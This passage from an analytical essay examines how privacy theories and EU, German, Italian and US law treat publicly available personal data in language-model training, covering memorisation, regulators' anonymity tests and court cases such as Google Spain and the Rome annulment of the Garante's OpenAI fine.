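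The 92 per cent figure combines two subjects, so it doesn't show how much attention memorisation alone received. A count of papers also doesn't measure how much harm each problem causes. But Mireshghallah and Li are probably right about people with an ordinary presence on the web. A model usually memorises a phone number only if it appears many times in the training data, while an agent with a search tool can find it on a single page. Contextual integrity applies equally whether the number came from the model's weights or from a search.

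### Training only on text meant for the public

Brown and colleagues conclude that developers can meaningfully guarantee privacy only if they train a model on text that people explicitly intended for fully public use, now and in the future. A user could then train a copy further on private messages, as long as nobody else used that copy.

They reject asking people for permission as an alternative. Even experts only partly understand what a model may reveal, so ordinary users can't make an informed choice. One person's secrets also appear in other people's messages, and everyone who knows a secret would have to agree. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) similarly argues against relying on privacy notices, because nobody can understand all the relevant facts when they click "agree". She wants rules about which flows of information are acceptable in each setting.

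Opting out can be difficult in practice. At the time of Gómez Ortega and colleagues' study, Meta asked people on its opt-out form to explain how the processing affected them, and warned that it might still use their information if it appeared in other people's posts. Several artists learned that Meta would not process their requests without evidence that its AI had produced their personal information. A user quoted in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which collects complaints about AI from social media, says that another, unnamed platform similarly demanded screenshots. Few people could provide such evidence, since even specialists have difficulty showing that a particular text was in a model's training data.

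Training only on text that was intended to be public would avoid these problems, but someone has to decide which text qualifies. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) suggests questions for developers, such as whether the people in the data know it is on the website, and whether they agreed to its collection or only accepted terms of service they hadn't read. It is sensible to ask these questions about one website, but nobody can answer them for billions of pages.

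It is also unclear whose intention counts. Someone who posts an enemy's address intends the public to see it, so a rule based on the author's wishes would let in the worst cases. A rule based on the wishes of everyone mentioned would exclude much journalism and history. Choosing openly licensed text doesn't solve this either, because a licence gives the author's permission, not that of the people described.

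Training models mostly on encyclopedias, official documents and published articles could greatly hinder AI development. Brown and colleagues themselves report that tangible improvements require about a tenfold increase in scale, including the amount of training data. ITIF's *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI* (2026) calls public internet data a foundational input and suggests that access to it, "among other factors", may help explain why American organisations produced 40 notable models in 2025, compared with 15 in China and three in the European Union. That comparison is weak evidence, because money, chips and skilled staff also differ between these places. But a model trained on the narrower range of texts would certainly learn less about how people talk to each other. The loss would probably be worst in languages with few such texts.

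*PETLP* (2025), which describes a procedure for using social media data in AI research, quotes an official opinion that indiscriminate data collection for AI may make people feel watched and lead them to censor themselves. If people stop posting advice and contact details, the public web becomes less useful to everyone, including the companies that train models on it.

Applying the proposal to all training data would require information that developers don't have, and would remove a lot of harmless text to prevent fairly rare disclosures. A narrower version seems more reasonable. Developers could exclude sources where the mismatch is obvious, such as leaked email collections and sites that exist to expose people. They could also remove contact details from forums and personal pages while keeping the conversation, and leave out deleted posts the next time they train a model. These changes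 still wouldn't help somebody like Novak unless chatbots' search tools followed similar rules.

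## How the law treats personal data that was already public

In the European Union, a phone number on a public web page is personal data, and a company needs a legal basis to copy it. Under California's privacy law, the same number often isn't protected. Many rules in both legal systems resemble one of the three definitions of privacy, though neither system adopts any of them outright.

### Public pages under the GDPR

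The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no general exception for personal data that is already public. Article 14 requires companies that get personal data from a source other than the person it describes to tell that person where it came from, including whether the source was publicly accessible. This duty would make little sense if the GDPR stopped protecting data once it was published.

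A company can use public personal data lawfully if it has one of six legal bases. One is consent, but developers can't get it from everyone mentioned on the web, so they mostly rely on another, their "legitimate interests". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, describes a three-step test for this basis in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The company must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, such as building a chatbot. It must need the data for this purpose and have no less intrusive way of achieving it. Finally, the interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh the company's interest.

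People's reasonable expectations matter in the last step. According to the board, regulators may ask whether the data was public, which website it came from and what privacy settings that site offered. They may also consider whether the person has any relationship with the company, how others might use the model, and whether the person knows the data is online.

These questions resemble Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, because they concern who shared the information, who received it and on what terms. But Nissenbaum presumes in favour of the established norm, whereas in the legal test expectations are one consideration among several. A company can also strengthen its case with extra safeguards, such as excluding certain websites.

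The campaign group Privacy International's explainer *Large language models and data protection* (2024) argues that indiscriminate scraping can't pass the test, partly because nobody would have expected this use of their posts before 2022. This argument is strong for an old forum signature but weaker for something posted last month. In May 2025, a court in Cologne refused an urgent request to stop Meta from training on public posts. It noted that search engines could find the posts anyway, and that users could object or make their posts private. These options do little for people who appear in somebody else's posts.

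### Sensitive facts that a person has "manifestly made public"

The GDPR prohibits the use of special categories of data, such as health and religion, unless an exception applies. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". For these categories, the GDPR works much like the sensitivity-based definition.

The exception for sensitive data that people have made public themselves doesn't cover everything that is publicly available. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the person had intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public. The EDPB's opinion likewise quotes an earlier report on ChatGPT, according to which the "mere fact that personal data is publicly accessible" doesn't show this intention. The exception probably applies if a man describes his depression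 on an open blog, but it doesn't apply if his sister describes it on hers, even though strangers can read both equally easily. Although the rule starts from a list of sensitive subjects, the exception depends on what the person intended. Brown and colleagues similarly distinguish accessible text from text meant for the public.

A program that collects billions of pages can't distinguish the man's blog from his sister's. The court also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in bulk and can't separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. Read literally, this ruling would make almost any large web crawl unlawful.

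Search engines would face the same problem, but the court had already held in *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019) that the prohibition applies to a search engine only within its responsibilities and capabilities. In practice, this means it applies when somebody asks the search engine to remove a link. AI developers could ask for similar treatment, but the comparison is imperfect because a search engine can remove a link quickly, while a developer can't easily remove a fact from a model's weights.

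### Google Spain and facts that become too easy to find

In 1998 the newspaper La Vanguardia printed two notices about the auction of property belonging to Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard with social security debts. A government ministry had ordered the paper to publish them. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still led to the notices, although the debts had long been settled. The Spanish regulator let the newspaper keep its pages but ordered Google to remove the links.

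The Court of Justice ruled in *Google Spain* (2014) that a search engine can be required to remove links from the results for a person's name, even if the linked page is lawful and stays online. It treated the search results as a separate use of the data by a separate company. Anyone who searched for the name got a structured overview of the person's life that would otherwise have been very hard to put together. The court added that data which was originally accurate and lawful can become irrelevant or excessive over time. Costeja, who brought the complaint, didn't have to show that the links had harmed him. If a person has a role in public life, the public's interest in finding the information may justify keeping the links.

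Of the three definitions, only contextual integrity explains this result. Different people were now likely to come across the notices, and for different reasons. The other two definitions don't apply, because the notices were never secret and debts are not a special category of data. The remedy also fits contextual integrity, since it covers only searches for the person's name. A historian looking for property auctions in 1998 can still find the notices.

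A chatbot that searches the web and summarises what it finds about a named person produces just the sort of overview that concerned the court. If the chatbot answers from memorised text, there is no link to remove, and the court didn't say in its ruling what should happen instead.

People still have trouble using the right to be forgotten, even for ordinary search results. Adnkronos's *Diritto all'oblio* (2026), a news agency report, describes a collective action in which a Milan court ordered Google to change its removal procedure. The court gave Google until 15 November 2026 to let applicants submit documents and to give understandable reasons for refusals.

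### Practical obscurity in the United States

The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly 25 years before *Google Spain*. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), journalists had asked the FBI for its summary of the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts with the help of a corrupt congressman. Much of the information in such a summary was already public but scattered across courthouses and police stations around the country.

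The court let the FBI withhold the summary. It saw a vast difference between records that somebody might find after a diligent search and a computerised summary in one place. It used the term "practical obscurity" for the protection people have when records about them are hard to find, and held that they have a privacy interest in keeping it. The court also said that freedom-of-information law exists to show citizens what their government is doing, and that one man's arrests would reveal little about that.

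Its reasoning is close to contextual integrity, because it depends on how the information would travel and the purpose of the disclosure. But the ruling is much narrower than *Google Spain*. It interprets one exemption in a law about government records, so it gives Medico no claim against a company that visits the courthouses and compiles the same summary itself.

Three months later, the same court showed that personal details have little protection once they have been released. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.*, a newspaper printed a rape victim's full name from a police report that a sheriff's department had left in its press room. The court held that making the newspaper pay damages violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. American law can therefore stop the government from compiling scattered facts, but it rarely restricts people who have lawfully obtained them.

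Other federal law offers little to someone whose public details turn up in a model's output. Stout (2026) reviews five federal privacy statutes in *LLMs Are Not Databases*, a paper for the International Center for Law and Economics, an American think tank. Each statute applies only to certain organisations. The medical privacy law HIPAA, for example, binds hospitals, insurers and their contractors, and another law stops video services from revealing what a customer watched. These laws partly resemble contextual integrity, because they depend on who holds the information and who receives it. However, the protection usually doesn't follow the data, so a medical detail that a hospital must keep confidential may lose its protection once it reaches a company the statute doesn't cover.

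American courts also recognise a claim for publicly disclosing private facts. The software developer in the GPT-2 study probably couldn't meet the claim's first requirement, because contact details on an open project page aren't private facts.

### California's exclusion and its law on AI systems

California has a broader privacy law, but it excludes "publicly available" information from its definition of personal information. The exclusion covers lawfully released government records, widely distributed media, and anything a business has a reasonable basis to believe the person lawfully made available to the general public. As Stout notes, the law also excludes truthful, lawfully obtained information on matters of public concern.

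In 2024 the California legislature passed AB 1008, an amendment that took effect in January 2025. Under it, personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems that can output it. A company can no longer argue that a phone number stops being personal information merely because a model stores it as weights.

The exclusion determines which information the law covers, and under the amendment, that information is still covered when it is inside an AI system. The software developer's contact details probably remain excluded even if a model memorises them, because the developer posted them for anyone to read. The law could apply to a model that can output details someone stole and posted on an obscure forum, because the details' owner never made them public.

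This distinction resembles the one between data that is publicly available and data that is intended for the public, but it offers less protection than contextual integrity would. Once people have lawfully published their details for everyone, the law doesn't require a new use to fit their reason for publishing them. The exclusion also depends on what the business could reasonably believe, which may be hard to establish when a program collected the pages and nobody read them.

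Stout writes that California's law "does not expressly treat machine-learning model weights as personal information" and concludes that the law doesn't cover weights unless they can reasonably be linked to a person or the model discloses something. The paper doesn't discuss AB 1008, which amended the law. The amendment mentions AI systems but not weights, so Stout's sentence may be literally correct. But the amendment requires only that a system be capable of outputting personal information, which weakens the conclusion that information inside a model doesn't matter until the model outputs it.

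### Hamburg's argument that models store no personal data

European regulators disagree about whether a model itself contains personal data. If it does, someone might demand that a company erase their data from the model, and the company needs a legal basis even to store the model.

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a paper by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, argues that a language model doesn't store personal data. Its example is a fictional woman called Mia Müller, whose name a typical model splits into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". None of these tokens contains information about her, and the model uses the same tokens in unrelated words. The weights record only how likely one token is to follow others in context. The commissioner contrasts this with data that the Court of Justice has treated as personal, such as IP addresses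 and marked exam scripts, which each relate to a particular person.

The commissioner also argues that extraction doesn't change this conclusion. Under the court's case law, information is personal only if someone can identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. Extraction usually takes a deliberate attack that requires expertise and may be illegal. The attacker also needs the training data to confirm that the output is real.

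The argument about tokens isn't convincing. An ordinary text file also stores Mia Müller's name as small units that occur in many other words, and it contains her name because it preserves their order. A model that has memorised a passage preserves the order too, as GPT-2 did with the developer's fax number. The weights can hold that number without holding most of their training text in this way.

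The argument about effort is stronger, because nobody has a practical way to extract most people's details from a model. But it doesn't cover every case, since GPT-2 produced the developer's details with hardly any prompting. Researchers need the training data to prove memorisation, but someone who wants to reach the developer can check a phone number by dialling it.

Hamburg's position still leaves people with some rights. The commissioner says that training must comply with the GDPR, and that people can demand access, correction or erasure for an AI system's inputs and outputs. If Fernando complained in Hamburg that a chatbot gave his number as a pharmacy's, the company might have to stop the chatbot from displaying the number. The company wouldn't have to change the model, and even if the training was unlawful, that alone wouldn't make it unlawful for another company to use the model.

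Other German regulators are more concerned. The law firm A&O Shearman (2024), in *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance*, reports that the state's regulator thinks people may be identifiable from numerically coded data and expects providers to assess whether others can obtain personal data from a system's output. The federal commissioner, BfDI (2025), says language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

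### The European board's test

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) said in December 2024 that AI models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. It says a model may have "absorbed" some of that data in its weights, and that information can relate to a person even in a form only a machine can read. A model designed to provide personal data about people in its training set, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can never be anonymous. Regulators have to assess other models case by case.

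Such a model counts as anonymous only if the probability of extracting a person's data directly from the model and the probability of a user obtaining it through queries, on purpose or by accident, are both insignificant for every person whose data the developer used. Regulators must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. These depend on the training data, how widely the model is available, what other information people have, the cost and time involved, and the available technology. A company that lets anyone download its weights therefore has more to prove than one that keeps them on its own servers. The assessment can also change as extraction methods improve.

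The board's method resembles the membership-based definition, because both concern what someone can learn from the model about the people in its training data. The opinion mentions membership inference among the risks. But the test covers only personal data, so a memorised software licence doesn't matter. It must be met "for any data subject", which makes it closer to the worst-case guarantee of differential privacy than to an average across people. A model that readily outputs one person's home address fails the test, however well it protects everyone else.

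The board gives no numerical threshold for "insignificant", so a developer can't know in advance how much testing is enough. Google found no personal details in a sample of memorised output, which would support a claim of anonymity but could hardly prove it for everyone whose data was used in training.

If a developer trained a model unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, a company that deploys it must check how the developer made it. If the model is anonymous, the unlawful training doesn't affect its later use, and the GDPR doesn't apply to that use unless it involves personal data. Hamburg takes a similar position on all language models, but the board requires the developer to show first that the model is anonymous.

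### Stout's argument from rarity

Stout accepts that models sometimes reproduce personal details but thinks regulators should focus on outputs. The paper describes memorisation as rare, mostly confined to repeated or predictable text, and usually the result of contrived prompts. Stout also notes that personal details in an output may come from a guess, a web search or something the user typed. A law that treats every such output as a leak from storage would therefore get the cause wrong and discourage useful systems.

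The point about causes is right, as Fernando's case shows, but the figures are less secure. Stout takes a rate of about 0.1 per cent from the GPT-2 study, which gave it only as a loose lower bound. Stout also cites a later study of open models, where 0.03 to 1.4 per cent of outputs contained training text. Most of that text wasn't personal, but even the lowest rate means that 300 in every million outputs contained training text.

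The paper also lists phone numbers among highly predictable text, which is true of their format but not of their digits.

Rarity supports Stout's view that strict rules for every model could impose burdens greater than the harm they prevent, but it doesn't settle the EDPB's question of whether a particular person's details can be obtained. Stout and the EDPB would both be concerned about a model that gives a stranger the developer's fax number. They disagree about whether the company must do anything before that happens.

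### The Italian case against OpenAI

A European court could have addressed some of these questions in a case about ChatGPT. In November 2024 the Italian regulator, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million. Among other violations, it found that OpenAI had started training on personal data without first identifying a legal basis. OpenAI appealed on ten grounds.

On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision of the Italian regulator (the Garante) against OpenAI. It considered only the first ground, that the Garante no longer had authority over the case. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. In February 2024, the Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as that establishment. The court held that, because the Garante hadn't yet made a final decision, it should then have passed the whole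 case to Ireland. The court therefore did not rule on whether the training was lawful.

The Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations. Christakis and Monga warn of an enforcement gap in *Establish, Then Escape* (2026). According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), they argue that it is unclear whether Ireland has authority over what OpenAI did before it had an establishment there, so possibly no regulator does.

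In June 2026 the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court, according to PPC Land. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* ends with the annulment, though the Garante may have lodged an appeal that isn't listed there.

### Scraping, anonymity and the definition of personal data in late 2026

When the EDPB adopted its opinion, it was still planning guidelines on anonymisation and on scraping for generative AI. It has since published draft guidelines on scraping, which were open for public consultation until 30 October 2026. The opinion refers regulators to criteria from 2014 for assessing anonymity, which cover whether somebody could single out a person in the data, link records about them or infer information about them. The board considers a model very likely to need a thorough risk assessment beyond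 these criteria.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a new test for what counts as personal data in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) calls the test "entity-relative". Under such a test, the same information could be personal data for a company that can identify the person but not for one that can't. This could have helped a business that runs someone else's model and has no realistic way to extract anyone's details from it.

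Member states resisted the proposal. IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026) describes a February draft that removed the new definition. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. That position keeps the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026).

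The governments also want to make AI training easier. The privacy group noyb says in *AI* (2026), its statement on the vote, that the position creates "massive loopholes for AI". The Council still has to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament and the Commission, so the existing definition remains in force.
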